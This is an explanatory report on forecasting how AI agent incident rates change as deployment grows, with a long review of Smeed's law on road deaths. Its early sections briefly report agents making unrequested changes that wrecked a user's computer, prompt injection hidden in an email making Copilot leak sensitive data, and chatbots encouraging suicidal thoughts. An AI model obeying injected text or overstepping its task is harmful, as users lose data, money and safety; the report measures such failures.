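# Forecasting how AI agent incident rates change as deployment scales

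## What does it mean for AI agents to get safer per use?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or making purchases, with limited human direction. A chatbot asked about flights to Lisbon returns a list, while an agent can pick a flight, pay for it and email the itinerary to the hotel. Meta launched one such agent, Muse, in the United States and Canada in September 2026. It browses the web, sends email and books travel, but people mostly use it to shop, and the average purchase is over $200, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). So a misread request can cost someone a couple of hundred dollars.

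How much harm agents do in a year depends on how much people use them, how often a use goes wrong and how severe each failure is. Even if developers make each task safer, yearly harm can still grow if customers hand over enough additional tasks.

AI agents are already widely used. More than 10 million people set up Muse in its first six weeks, and a quarter of them use it daily. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its own personal agents, Dots, to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan, according to Bonifacic's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (2026). OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that its coding agent, Codex, had passed 5 million weekly users by June. By October, Codex and ChatGPT for Work together had more than 40 million, according to 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), a Chinese summary of an American report.

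Large firms are ahead of smaller ones in scaling agents. In a McKinsey survey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue reported scaling agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent. The survey's 1,719 respondents answered about their own employers, and Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, warns against reading the survey as a count of firms.

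### Incidents, near misses and exposure

An incident is an event in which an AI system's use causes harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines agent incidents almost identically and includes indirect harm. In one of its examples, an agent with remote access to a user's computer made changes nobody had asked for and left the machine unusable. In another, security testers hid instructions in an email and got Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent to reveal sensitive data. Because the attackers were testers, this case is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

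The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, makes a similar distinction. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out its definitions. An incident leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment, while a "hazard" could plausibly lead to one of these outcomes. A hazard is somewhat broader than a near miss, because a dangerous circumstance can count as a hazard before anything has happened.

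Severity is the harm or loss caused by one incident. It needs a separate term because an unwanted $200 purchase and the loss of a company's customer records each count as one incident.

Counting incidents requires a rule for what counts as one. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures and security tests, counts records rather than victims or news articles, so a failure that affects a thousand people can be a single record. The full catalogue has 487 records, and in 336 of them a generative AI system itself took the action.

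Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could occur, such as tasks run or hours worked. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, call it "the opportunity for harm to occur". The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure. An incident count alone is a poor measure of safety because, as Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, a system with more users can have more failures without being less reliable.

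An agent's incident rate per opportunity can be much higher than its rate per use, because not every use exposes the agent to a hazard. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes tests in which experimenters planted hazards in an agent's surroundings, including prompt injection, which is text meant to redirect an agent that reads it. With one model, Qwen3.5 122B, the attack took effect in 10 per cent of all runs. The planted text reached the model in only 44 per cent of runs, and the attack took effect in 22 per cent of those. If the same model began to read more of its surroundings, the rate across all runs would rise even if the rate among exposed runs stayed the same.

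### The harm identity

With these terms, total harm breaks into three factors:

**total harm = use × incidents per use × harm per incident**

Suppose people run 50 million agent tasks in a year, one task in 10,000 causes an incident, and the average incident costs $200. That makes 5,000 incidents and $1 million of harm. If use doubles and the incident rate halves, the total is still $1 million. If use and the incident rate stay at their original levels, but agents gain access to business accounts and the average incident costs $2,000, the total is $10 million.

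A forecaster who uses the identity has to commit to a number for each of its three factors, though the identity is true by definition and explains nothing by itself. It also shows that "safer per use" is ambiguous, because the phrase can mean fewer incidents per use or less harm per use. Harm per use is the incident rate multiplied by average severity, so a falling incident rate reduces it only if severity does not rise enough to cancel the drop. A few very large losses can dominate the severity average.

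Nobody observes all the incidents. What databases and regulators hold is a part of them:

**recorded incidents = true incidents × reporting rate**

The reporting rate is the share of incidents that reach a database or official record. If true incidents fall from 1,000 to 800 in a year while the reporting rate rises from 5 to 10 per cent as journalists take more interest, recorded incidents rise from 50 to 80, a 60 per cent increase despite the fall in true incidents. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) identify the same three influences on a raw count: how often harm occurs per unit of exposure, how widely people use the system, and how readily incidents are observed and reported.

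A low reporting rate is less of a problem than a changing one. If one incident in twenty is reported every year, each year's count is too low by the same factor, so the trend is still accurate. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they work with trends. The approach is reasonable, but it depends on reporting having held steady, which is hard to argue for a new technology that attracts heavy press coverage.

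### Per user, per task or per token?

"Use" has no natural unit, and even "users" can be counted in several ways. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports that over 3 million people prompted Muse at least once a week and over 4 million used it in some way. Three weeks later, Meta said 10 million people had set it up. A hundred incidents would be about 33 per million users on the narrowest count and 10 per million on the broadest.

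The number of tasks per user also changes over time. OpenAI reports that people increasingly run several Codex tasks in parallel, so incidents per user can rise even if each task is as safe as before. Agents are also taking on longer jobs, which increases the number of tokens per task. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and developers usually bill by the token.

In a hypothetical case, an agent causes 100 incidents in the first year and 400 in the second. Over the same period, the number of tasks doubles, each task uses five times as many tokens and takes four times as long, and the price per token falls by 80 per cent.

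| Unit | Use, year 1 | Use, year 2 | Incident rate, year 1 | Incident rate, year 2 | Change in rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 100,000 | 125,000 | 1 per 1,000 | 3.2 per 1,000 | +220% |
| Tasks | 1 million | 2 million | 1 per 10,000 | 2 per 10,000 | +100% |
| Agent-hours | 100,000 | 800,000 | 1 per 1,000 | 0.5 per 1,000 | −50% |
| Tokens | 20 billion | 200 billion | 5 per billion | 2 per billion | −60% |
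| Dollars spent | $100,000 | $200,000 | 1 per $1,000 | 2 per $1,000 | +100% |

The agent's maker could truthfully announce that incidents per token had fallen by 60 per cent, even though a task was now twice as likely to go wrong, as a critic could point out. The total is 400 incidents whether use is measured in tokens or tasks, because the harm identity works in any unit as long as its first two factors use the same one.

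The right unit for an incident rate depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to let an agent book a holiday wants the rate per task, while an insurer might want it per dollar of business handled. Tokens seem the weakest choice for measuring safety because most tokens create no opportunity for harm. An agent that uses ten times as many tokens to reason before making the same purchase has a lower incident rate per token but is no safer. Counting by task is also flawed, because a one-line email and a week of programming each count as one task. A rate per task of a stated kind and length is probably the best available measure, though few public figures are reported that way.

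Mixed units are even harder to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI, finds use rising faster than incidents, which may well be right. But its usage index blends users, tokens and spending, and its incident index combines harms with near misses, so the size of the gap has no clear meaning in tasks or dollars.

### Elasticity

A simple way to describe how incidents respond to growth is a power law:

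**incidents = k × use^b**

Here k is a constant that sets the scale and b is the elasticity: the percentage change in incidents that goes with a one per cent change in use. Dividing both sides by use gives the incident rate, k × use^(b − 1), so the rate falls as use grows whenever b is below 1. The effect of a doubling of use shows the possible cases:

- With b above 1, incidents outpace use. At b = 1.2 they rise by 130 per cent and the rate goes up by 15 per cent.
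- With b equal to 1, incidents double too, and the rate stays where it was.
- With b between 0 and 1, each use is safer but the total still grows. At b = 0.5 incidents rise by 41 per cent while the rate drops by 29 per cent.
- With b below 0, the total itself shrinks. At b = −0.3 incidents fall by 19 per cent and the rate by 59 per cent.

If b is 0, the total number of incidents stays the same however much use grows. The best-known precedent for this kind of curve is Smeed's law, a 1949 formula for road deaths. Its b for the number of vehicles is one third if population stays fixed.

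With two observations, b is the logarithm of the growth factor for incidents divided by the logarithm of the growth factor for use. In the invented case above, incidents grew fourfold while tasks doubled, which gives b = 2. Tokens grew tenfold, which gives b = 0.6. Because the same history can give an elasticity above or below 1 depending on how use is measured, any reported value of b has to include the unit of use.

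The elasticity b also doesn't isolate the effect of growth in use. As use rises, developers release better models, users learn what to delegate and attackers learn what to exploit, and a b fitted to yearly data combines the effects of all these changes. If developers stopped improving their agents, last year's b would be a poor guide to next year. The formula is also limited for long forecasts because, with a fixed b between 0 and 1, the total number of incidents rises for as long as use does. A forecaster who expects incidents to peak while use is still growing must therefore also expect b to change.

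### The break-even rule

For a yearly forecast there is an even simpler test. Let use grow by a factor g, and let the incident rate fall by a fraction x. The number of incidents stays the same if g × (1 − x) = 1, which rearranges to:

**x = 1 − 1/g**

When use doubles, the incident rate per use must fall by 50 per cent to keep the total number of incidents steady. The rate must fall by 67 per cent if use triples and by 77 per cent if it grows 4.4-fold. Codex's weekly users grew more than sixfold between February and June 2026, so incidents per user would have had to fall by more than 83 per cent in about four months to keep the total steady.

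The required percentage falls get closer together as they approach 100, which makes fast growth look less demanding than it is. If use grows eightfold instead of fourfold, the required fall rises only from 75 to 87.5 per cent, but the incident rate must end up half as high. If use doubles every year for five years, it grows 32-fold, and the rate must end about 97 per cent below where it began. When severity changes as well, holding total *harm* steady means replacing g with the growth in use multiplied by the growth in harm per incident. If use doubles and the average incident does twice as much harm, the rate has to fall by 75 per cent.

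### A falling rate and a falling total

A falling incident rate doesn't necessarily mean that total harm is falling, though readers often assume it does. An estimate by Mengesha and colleagues shows how much the two trends can differ, although it covers chatbots rather than agents. They estimated how often American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. They started from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied that share to the estimated number of American users of all chatbots. Then they multiplied by the share of bad responses, which they put at roughly 60 per cent until July 2025 and 8 per cent by the end of that year.

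Conversations at risk rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and those with a bad response rose by two thirds, from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Chatbots still became safer per conversation, as the rate of bad responses fell from 60 to 33 per cent, a drop of 44 per cent. With three times as many conversations, the rate would have had to fall by 67 per cent to keep the number of bad ones from rising.

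The inputs are rough because one company's figures stand in for a whole industry. When Mengesha and colleagues simulated the uncertainty in their estimates, the simulation assigned 59 per cent to exposure rising while the rate fell, 10 per cent to both rising, and the rest to no clear classification. They call the first pattern "Mitigating" and point out that harm can still be large and growing under it.

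A person deciding whether to trust an agent with a credit card needs to know the incident rate per use, but a bank staffing its refunds department needs to know the total number of incidents. To estimate that total, the bank must also know how many customers will give agents their cards next year.

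## What is Smeed's law, and did it hold?

Smeed's law is a formula that estimates a country's annual road deaths from its population and its number of registered motor vehicles. Reuben Smeed, a British statistician, derived it from figures for 1938. According to the law, among countries with the same population, those with more vehicles have fewer deaths per vehicle but more deaths in total.

The formula described differences between countries fairly well until about 1970. From the mid-1970s it predicted far too many deaths in rich countries, where yearly deaths were falling while the number of vehicles grew. Researchers still disagree about whether the law holds, partly because some use the name for Smeed's exact exponents and others only for the claim that deaths per vehicle fall as a country gets more vehicles.

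### Smeed's formula

Smeed's formula comes from a comparison of 20 countries that he presented to the Royal Statistical Society in November 1948 and published in *Some statistical aspects of road safety research* (Smeed, 1949). He plotted each country's road deaths per registered vehicle in 1938 against its motorization, the number of vehicles per person. On logarithmic scales, the points lay close to a straight line, as they would under a power law. Gaudry and Fridstrøm (2023) remark in *Road traffic intensity of GDP and the explanation of national peaks* that the method was simple enough to carry out with a slide rule and graph paper.

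With D for yearly deaths, N for registered vehicles and P for population, the law is:

**D = 0.0003 × (N × P²)^(1/3)**

Dividing both sides by N gives deaths per vehicle, the form that Smeed plotted:

**D/N = 0.0003 × (N/P)^(−2/3)**

Dividing by P instead gives deaths per person:

**D/P = 0.0003 × (N/P)^(1/3)**

As vehicles per person rise, deaths per vehicle fall and deaths per person rise. With population fixed, the elasticity of deaths with respect to vehicles is one third. Ten times as many vehicles means 10^(1/3), or 2.15, times as many deaths, and 0.215 times as many deaths per vehicle. For an imaginary country of 10 million people, the formula gives these results:

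| Vehicles | Vehicles per person | Deaths a year | Deaths per 10,000 vehicles | Deaths per 100,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 646 | 64.6 | 6.5 |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 1,392 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| 10 million | 1 | 3,000 | 3.0 | 30.0 |

Under Smeed's law, deaths double when the number of vehicles grows eightfold and the population stays the same. If vehicles and population both double, deaths also double, because the two exponents add up to one. The low elasticity therefore applies only to adding vehicles to a given population.

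The formula has no term for time, so a country with the same population and number of vehicles in 1938 and 1998 should have the same number of deaths in both years, even if its cars, roads and hospitals had changed. It also implies that total deaths cannot fall while vehicles and population both grow.

### Later samples

Smeed's law held up in early checks. Smeed was satisfied that it fitted Britain from 1909 to 1947, and he later tested it on 68 countries for 1957 to 1966. Gaudry and Fridstrøm report that he said he did not know why it held, in a discussion at the Université de Montréal in 1973 or 1974.

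John Adams, a geographer at University College London, retested the law on 62 countries in 1980 and concluded that the slope had barely changed. Gaudry and Fridstrøm point out that Adams published only graphs of fitted lines, with no numerical estimates or significance tests. Such graphs show that deaths per vehicle fall, but not whether the exponent is a third, a half or zero.

*Further research on accident rates in developing countries* (Jacobs and Cutting, 1986) reports that refitting Smeed's formula to his original group of countries for 1950, 1960 and 1970 showed relatively little change from 1938. By 1980, however, deaths per vehicle in those countries were markedly lower at any given level of vehicle ownership. Jacobs and Cutting also fitted the same kind of equation to 20 developing countries in 1980 and got an exponent of −0.65 and a constant of 0.00036. Smeed's figures for mostly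 rich countries in 1938 were −0.66 and 0.0003. At 0.1 vehicles per person, the two equations differ by about 15 per cent. Jacobs and Cutting suggest that developing countries in 1980 were in much the same situation as rich ones had been in 1938.

Gaudry and Fridstrøm estimated the exponents for vehicles and population separately, without requiring them to add up to one. (Two lines of their table misprint the population term as a divisor, but it is correct in the logarithmic equation they estimated.) On 210 observations from Smeed's data for 1938 to 1946, the exponent was 0.408 for vehicles and 0.699 for population. On 918 observations for 1965 to 1998, it was −0.058 for vehicles and 1.100 for population. Taken literally, the later estimate means that a tenfold increase in vehicles goes with about 12 per cent fewer deaths, whereas under Smeed's formula deaths would more than double.

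The formula began to grossly overpredict deaths in advanced countries in the mid-1970s. Gaudry and Fridstrøm trace this to 18 countries where yearly deaths peaked between 1970 and 1974 and then declined. Part of the failure may also come from extrapolating beyond Smeed's range. All the points from the 1930s lie below 230 vehicles per 1,000 people, while Gaudry and Fridstrøm's data from 1965 onwards are spread more evenly up to much higher levels.

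In Koren and Borsos's more recent analysis of 139 countries in 2007, described in *From Increasing to Decreasing Fatality Figures*, Smeed's formula also overestimated deaths at high motorization, above 0.2 to 0.3 vehicles per person. But the level of motorization can't be the full explanation, because deaths per person in the United States were still rising well past that threshold. They peaked in 1972, when the country had 0.59 cars per person.

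Other estimates from the late twentieth century are much closer to Smeed's. Jacobs (1986), in *Road accident fatality rates in developing countries*, used 1980 data for a mix of rich and poor countries and found exponents of 0.299 for vehicles and 0.594 for population. *A statistical model to compare road mortality in OECD countries* pooled data for 21 countries from 1980 to 1994. It estimated elasticities of 0.96 for population and 0.28 for vehicles per head, where Smeed's law implies 1 and 0.33.

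| Estimate | Data | Exponent for vehicles | Exponent for population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smeed | 20 countries, 1938 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Gaudry and Fridstrøm | Smeed's data, 1938–46 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Jacobs and Cutting | 20 developing countries, 1980 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Jacobs | Rich and poor countries, 1980 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| *A statistical model to compare road mortality in OECD countries* | 21 countries, 1980–94 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
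| Gaudry and Fridstrøm | Pooled countries, 1965–98 | −0.06 | 1.10 |

The last two rows cover overlapping periods and similar countries, yet they differ on whether more vehicles go with more deaths. The most likely reason is that the equations include different variables. The OECD model has seven explanatory variables, including the share of buses and coaches among motor vehicles, while Gaudry and Fridstrøm's retest has only vehicles and population. Vehicle numbers rose over the 33 years studied while roads became safer for many reasons, so their equation attributes much of the improvement to vehicles. Their estimate of −0.058 is good evidence that Smeed's two variables no longer predict deaths, but it would be a mistake to read it as the effect of putting one more car on the road.

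Even a small difference in method changes the exponent. When Jacobs fitted Smeed's ratio form to the same 1980 countries, the slope was −0.84, which implies an exponent of 0.16 for vehicles, compared with 0.30 in the separate regression. The ratio form forces the two exponents to add up to one, whereas in the separate regression they added up to 0.89.

### Vehicles on both axes

Another problem with Smeed's graph, which more data would not fix, is that the number of vehicles appears on both axes. The vertical axis is deaths divided by vehicles, and the horizontal axis is vehicles divided by people.

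Suppose vehicles had no effect on deaths at all, and every country lost the same fraction c of its population on the roads each year. Then D = cP, and dividing by N gives:

**D/N = c × (P/N) = c × (N/P)^(−1)**

Suppose three countries each have 10 million people and 2,000 road deaths. The one with 100,000 vehicles has 200 deaths per 10,000 vehicles, the one with a million has 20, and the one with 5 million has 4. If we plot deaths per vehicle against vehicles per person on logarithmic scales, as Smeed did, the three countries fall on a straight line with a slope of −1. This would look like a law of improving safety, although the same number of people die in each country.

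A downward slope therefore says little, and the useful information lies in how far the slope is from −1. If deaths follow D = k × N^b × P^(1 − b), then:

**D/N = k × (N/P)^(b − 1)**

Smeed's slope of −2/3 corresponds to b = 1/3. A slope of −1 means that the number of vehicles doesn't affect total deaths, and a slope of zero means that deaths rise in proportion to vehicles. Gaudry and Fridstrøm's estimate for 1965 to 1998 corresponds to a slope close to −1. Deaths per vehicle therefore still fall steeply with motorization in that sample, even though Smeed's formula had failed by then.

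The shared variable also makes the fit look better than it is. In Jacobs and Cutting's 20 developing countries, the correlation between the logarithms of vehicles per person and deaths per vehicle was −0.908, so motorization accounted for about 82 per cent of the variation. Replacing deaths per vehicle with deaths per person changes the slope from −0.65 to +0.35 and leaves every country exactly as far above or below the line, but motorization then accounts for only about 58 per cent of the variation. The other 24 percentage points came from dividing deaths by vehicles.

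Still, 58 per cent indicates a substantial relationship. In 1980, the more motorized of those countries did tend to have more deaths per person, as Smeed's law implies. The ratio problem casts more doubt on the law's apparently near-perfect fit than on its exponent of one third.

Errors in the vehicle count are more serious because they can distort the exponent. If a registry still counts scrapped cars and overstates the number of vehicles by 20 per cent, vehicles per person will be 20 per cent too high and deaths per vehicle 17 per cent too low. This moves the country down and to the right on the graph, along a line with a slope of −1. If countries' registries differ enough in accuracy, these errors pull the fitted slope towards −1. Koren and Borsos found odd loops in the data for Thailand and Taiwan, which they suspect come from faulty registration figures or changes in how vehicles were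 registered.

Errors in death counts could have the opposite effect. The World Health Organization estimated that true road deaths in Bangladesh, India and Myanmar were 1.5 to 7 times the reported figures. If reporting rates are lowest in countries with few vehicles, those countries have more deaths per vehicle than the graph shows, and the true line is steeper. The two kinds of error could partly cancel, but the graph can't show whether they do.

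One way around the ratio problem is to leave vehicles out and test how well population alone predicts deaths. In *Setting local road death targets through urban scaling*, Pereira, dos Santos and colleagues (2026) compared 193 countries in 2021, when about 1.16 million people died on the roads. Deaths rose with population to the power 1.054, with a standard error of 0.022, which they treat as proportional. Smeed's law would produce the same result if large countries were, on average, no more motorized than small ones, so the result doesn't establish that vehicles don't matter. Deaths per 100,000 people ranged from 1.3 in the Maldives to 37.4 in Guinea, so population alone leaves large differences between countries unexplained.

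Some writers believe that a society holds its road deaths per person roughly constant. *American society keeps a lid on the number of deaths from guns* (2024) describes an American road death rate that fluctuated around 22.5 per 100,000 people from the mid-1920s, even as the number of cars kept increasing. If the rate were strictly constant, the elasticity of American road deaths with respect to the number of cars would be zero at a fixed population. Gaudry and Fridstrøm reject an earlier version of the claim, made by Marchetti. Their position is more convincing, because the rate in Marchetti's own data ranged from 16 to about 32 between 1920 and 1990, which is too wide a range to call constant.

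Dividing deaths by vehicles can also badly misrepresent how dangerous a country's roads are. In 1980, according to Jacobs, Kenya had 141 deaths per 10,000 vehicles and Great Britain had 3.3, a ratio of more than 40. When Jacobs instead divided deaths by a combination of vehicles and population, using exponents of 0.3 and 0.6, Kenya's figure was only about three times Britain's. Field studies suggest the smaller gap is nearer the truth. At similar traffic levels, pedestrians crossing busy streets in Nairobi faced about 3.5 times the risk of those in British towns. Injury accidents on the road between Nairobi and Mombasa occurred at about five times the rate on comparable European roads.

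Jacobs found that ranking countries by deaths per vehicle gave almost the reverse order of ranking them by deaths per person. Poor countries with few cars, such as Ethiopia, ranked highest by deaths per vehicle and lowest by deaths per person.

### Comparing countries in one year

Smeed's 1938 comparison shows how deaths differed between countries with few vehicles and countries with many, not how deaths change as one country acquires more vehicles. Using it as a forecast requires assuming that Portugal would have America's 1938 death rate once it reached America's 1938 level of motorization.

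There are good reasons to doubt this. Jacobs and Cutting point out that income, vehicle ownership, road density and medical facilities all tend to increase together as a country develops. When they put several such variables into one regression for deaths per vehicle, only vehicle ownership remained significant. They warn that vehicle ownership had "explained" most of the variation due to the other variables because it was so closely related to them.

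Their figures for 1970 to 1980 allow a direct test. If each country had moved along Smeed's line, we could calculate the change in its deaths per vehicle from the change in its vehicles per person. For example, India's vehicles per person rose by 89 per cent, so its deaths per vehicle should have fallen to 1.89^(−2/3), or 0.65, times their earlier level.

| Country | Change in vehicles per person | Change in deaths per vehicle, Smeed's law | Change in deaths per vehicle, actual |
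| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | +8% | −5% | −47% |
| Great Britain | +22% | −12% | −37% |
| United States | +29% | −16% | −34% |
| Spain | +109% | −39% | −48% |
| Brazil | +175% | −49% | −24% |
| Thailand | +63% | −28% | +42% |
| India | +89% | −35% | +17% |
| Pakistan | +143% | −45% | +37% |

All ten rich countries in the data did better than the formula predicted, and 14 of the 18 developing countries did worse. In seven of the developing countries, deaths per vehicle rose as vehicles per person rose, the opposite of what the law predicts. Better recording of deaths may explain part of the rise in deaths per vehicle. Yet when Jacobs and Cutting compared developing countries in 1980, the last year of the period, they found an exponent almost identical to Smeed's. A close fit across countries in one year is evidently little guide to how deaths changed over time in any one of them.

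The result also depends on which places are compared. Pereira and colleagues found that deaths were roughly proportional to population across countries, but not within them. Among Brazilian municipalities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, deaths rose with population to the power 0.844, so a city ten times larger had about 30 per cent fewer deaths per person. American counties showed a similar pattern. Even a sound regression across countries would therefore give wrong predictions for cities, and vice versa.

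### Andreassen's and Broughton's objections

D. C. Andreassen argued against a universal exponent in 1985. Jacobs reports Andreassen's comparison of three countries with fairly similar levels of motorization. Deaths doubled when the number of vehicles rose eightfold in the United States, fourfold in Australia and twofold in New Zealand, which correspond to elasticities of one third, one half and one. The American elasticity matches Smeed's law exactly, while New Zealand's implies that deaths per vehicle would not have fallen at all as the number of vehicles grew.

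Andreassen also argued that one year's data could not produce a formula for every country, according to *A Review of the 1985 Andreassen Model to Predict the Fatality Rate* (Agus, 2016). His alternative kept Smeed's two variables but let each country have its own constant and exponents. This is more realistic but loses most of the law's appeal, because a country needs a long record of deaths before anyone can estimate its formula. The two variables may not suit every place either. When Agus applied Andreassen's model to West Java in Indonesia, using data for 2007 to 2010, population had no significant effect, and the replacement equation used only vehicles, with an exponent of 0.509.

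Broughton (1988), in *Predictive models of road accident fatalities*, objected that certain authors had "glorified" one of Smeed's relations with the title of a law. Others had then used it as a standard for judging national road safety. In the 1970s figures, deaths per vehicle in the United States fell by twice as much as Smeed's formula predicted, which would count as a success by that standard. Yet this was the smallest fall among the ten rich countries in Jacobs and Cutting's data. The whole group had moved away from Smeed's line, so doing better than the formula predicted did not set a country apart.

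Broughton developed other models and considered them sound for predicting totals, but he found they could detect only the largest changes in trend. A model may forecast next year's deaths well but be useless for judging whether this year's safety law worked.

### Australia's record since 1925

The Australian government's yearly series is long enough to show the formula working and then failing in one country. The published rates per vehicle and per person also imply the number of vehicles. For 1980 this is 7.61 million, within half a per cent of the figure listed by the website Science Serving Society.

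| Year | Vehicles per person | Deaths, actual | Deaths, Smeed's formula | Deaths per 100,000 vehicles | Deaths per 100,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1925 | 0.05 | 700 | 660 | 229 | 11.8 |
| 1938 | 0.12 | 1,483 | 1,030 | 173 | 21.5 |
| 1950 | 0.17 | 1,643 | 1,360 | 118 | 20.1 |
| 1960 | 0.28 | 2,468 | 2,010 | 87 | 24.0 |
| 1970 | 0.38 | 3,798 | 2,710 | 80 | 30.4 |
| 1980 | 0.52 | 3,272 | 3,540 | 43 | 22.3 |
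| 1990 | 0.59 | 2,331 | 4,300 | 23 | 13.7 |
| 2000 | 0.65 | 1,817 | 4,980 | 15 | 9.5 |

Between 1925 and 1970, Australia broadly followed Smeed's law. Vehicles per person rose about sevenfold, deaths per vehicle fell by 65 per cent, and deaths per person rose. The formula was within 6 per cent of the actual number of deaths in 1925, but by 1970 Australia had 40 per cent more deaths than the formula predicted.

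The exponent depends heavily on the choice of years. In the per-person form of the law, Smeed's value is 0.33. The change from 1938 to 1970 gives a close match, 0.31, but the change from 1950 to 1970 gives 0.52, and the change from 1925 to 1938 gives 0.68.

After 1970, no positive exponent fits the data, because vehicles per person rose by another 71 per cent by 2000 while deaths per person fell by 69 per cent. For 2000, the formula predicts 2.7 times the actual number of deaths. *Road manslaughter*, an article on motorization and road deaths, credits the seatbelt and helmet laws of 1970 and 1971 with starting to curb the upward trend. Adams would dispute that explanation.

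Australia also shows how the ratio problem can mislead someone who follows a single country. In the table, deaths per vehicle fall from 229 to 80 and then to 15, while deaths per person reverse direction around 1970. A forecaster who had watched only deaths per vehicle would have had little warning that total deaths were about to change direction.

Registered vehicles are also an imperfect measure of exposure. Between 1940 and 1945, Australian road deaths fell by 35 per cent while registered vehicles fell by only about 4 per cent, presumably because people drove much less during the war. Distance driven would be a better measure, but Australia's series includes it only from 1971. From then until 2000, deaths per vehicle-kilometre fell by 78 per cent and deaths per vehicle by 79 per cent, so less driving per vehicle explains little of the later decline.

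Smeed's exponents of one third for vehicles and two thirds for population can still fit the data if the constant, 0.0003, is replaced each year with whatever value gives the correct death toll. For Australia, that value would have had to fall by 74 per cent between 1970 and 2000, or about 4.4 per cent a year. Most of the forecast would then depend on the change in the constant, which Smeed's law does not predict.

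### Adams's defence

Adams has continued to defend the law as a description of the long run. In *Two methods of transport-safety myth building* (2011), he writes that deaths per vehicle-kilometre in Britain had fallen by about 5 per cent a year since 1950, to about one twentieth of their original level. He says this is the process Smeed first described in 1949, and that it appears in countries at all levels of motorization. The decline began long before seat belts and drink-driving laws, and Adams takes this as a sign that those measures had little to do with it.

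Zainuddin and Kuniyuki (2022) offer some support for the law in *A consideration of the transition of traffic accident fatalities using Smeedʼs Law*. They examined 34 countries and concluded that it remained valid over extended periods, though countries' paths varied with their economic development. They also judged it almost impossible to analyse all the countries meaningfully in a single way, and found deaths per vehicle especially hard to interpret in rich countries.

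Adams's defence is reasonable as a claim about direction. Deaths per vehicle fell over the long run in Britain, Australia and other rich countries, both before and after total deaths peaked. The rate rose in India, Pakistan and Thailand during the 1970s, which counts against the claim, but Adams could fairly reply that ten years is a short time.

His British figures are nevertheless hard to reconcile with Smeed's exponent. Koren and Borsos put British car ownership at 0.21 per person in 1966. Even if Britain had reached one vehicle per person, Smeed's law would have reduced deaths per vehicle only to about 35 per cent of their 1966 level, whereas a decline of 5 per cent a year brings the rate to about 10 per cent by 2011. The comparison mixes vehicles with vehicle-kilometres, but the distance driven per vehicle would have had to change enormously to close the gap.

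A decline of 5 per cent a year also differs from Smeed's law in that it ties the death rate to time, while Smeed tied it to the number of vehicles. The two patterns are hard to tell apart as long as motorization rises steadily, but in Australia it slowed, and vehicles per person grew by just 10 per cent between 1990 and 2000. Smeed's law predicted a 6 per cent fall in deaths per vehicle over that decade, and the actual fall was 37 per cent.

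## Why did deaths per vehicle fall?

Researchers disagree about why deaths per vehicle fell as car ownership grew. Some think road users learned to cope with traffic. Others credit the shift from walking to riding in cars, or better cars, roads, laws and hospitals. Still others believe that drivers adjust their behaviour until deaths reach a level that people tolerate. The disagreement matters for forecasting because only some of these causes would keep lowering the rate if traffic stopped growing.

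Growth in traffic should, by itself, have made each kilometre more dangerous. Kopits and Cropper (2008), in *Why Have Traffic Fatalities Declined in Industrialised Countries*, explain why with a simple model. Two cars collide if they are in the same place at the same time and neither driver avoids the crash. Let M be the total distance driven in a year, L the length of the road network and q the chance that a driver fails to avoid a crash. The number of two-car crashes is then proportional to:

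**q² × M² / L**

If traffic doubles on the same roads, two-car crashes quadruple, which is an elasticity of 2. Crashes between cars and pedestrians double if people walk as much as before. Smeed's elasticity of deaths with respect to vehicles was only one third, so whatever made driving safer had to offset the extra crashes from crowding before deaths per vehicle could fall.

### Learning by road users

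Adams calls the fall in deaths a "social learning process". Presumably children learn to look before they cross, drivers learn what other drivers are likely to do, and both pass their habits on. Small gains in care could prevent many crashes, because the formula squares q. If every driver becomes half as likely to fail to avoid a crash, two-car crashes fall by 75 per cent.

Koornstra (1992), in *The Evolution of Mobility and Road Safety*, built a model on a similar idea. In it, travel grows along an S-shaped curve and eventually levels off, while the death rate falls along a curve from mathematical learning theory. Koornstra applied the model to long records from Japan, the United States, Britain and Germany.

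A learning curve doesn't show whose learning lowered the death rate. A rate that falls smoothly for decades would look much the same whether engineers were improving brakes or surgeons were getting better at treating head injuries.

There is also some evidence against a simple version of the theory, in which roads become safer because fewer drivers are beginners. Kopits and Cropper used yearly growth in the number of vehicles as a rough measure of drivers' inexperience. In several countries this growth slowed from about 6 to 2 per cent a year. They estimate that the slowdown reduced vehicle occupants' deaths per kilometre driven by at most 3 or 4 per cent, while the actual fall averaged 76 per cent.

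If road users did learn something, it is more likely to have been caution than skill at handling a car. Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a book chapter by the General Motors researcher Leonard Evans, points out that driver training had shown little influence on crash rates. Young men had the best perceptual and motor skills but also the most crashes. Americans with national competition licences from a sports car club crashed more on ordinary roads than comparable drivers did, though this may be because risk-takers are keener to get such a licence.

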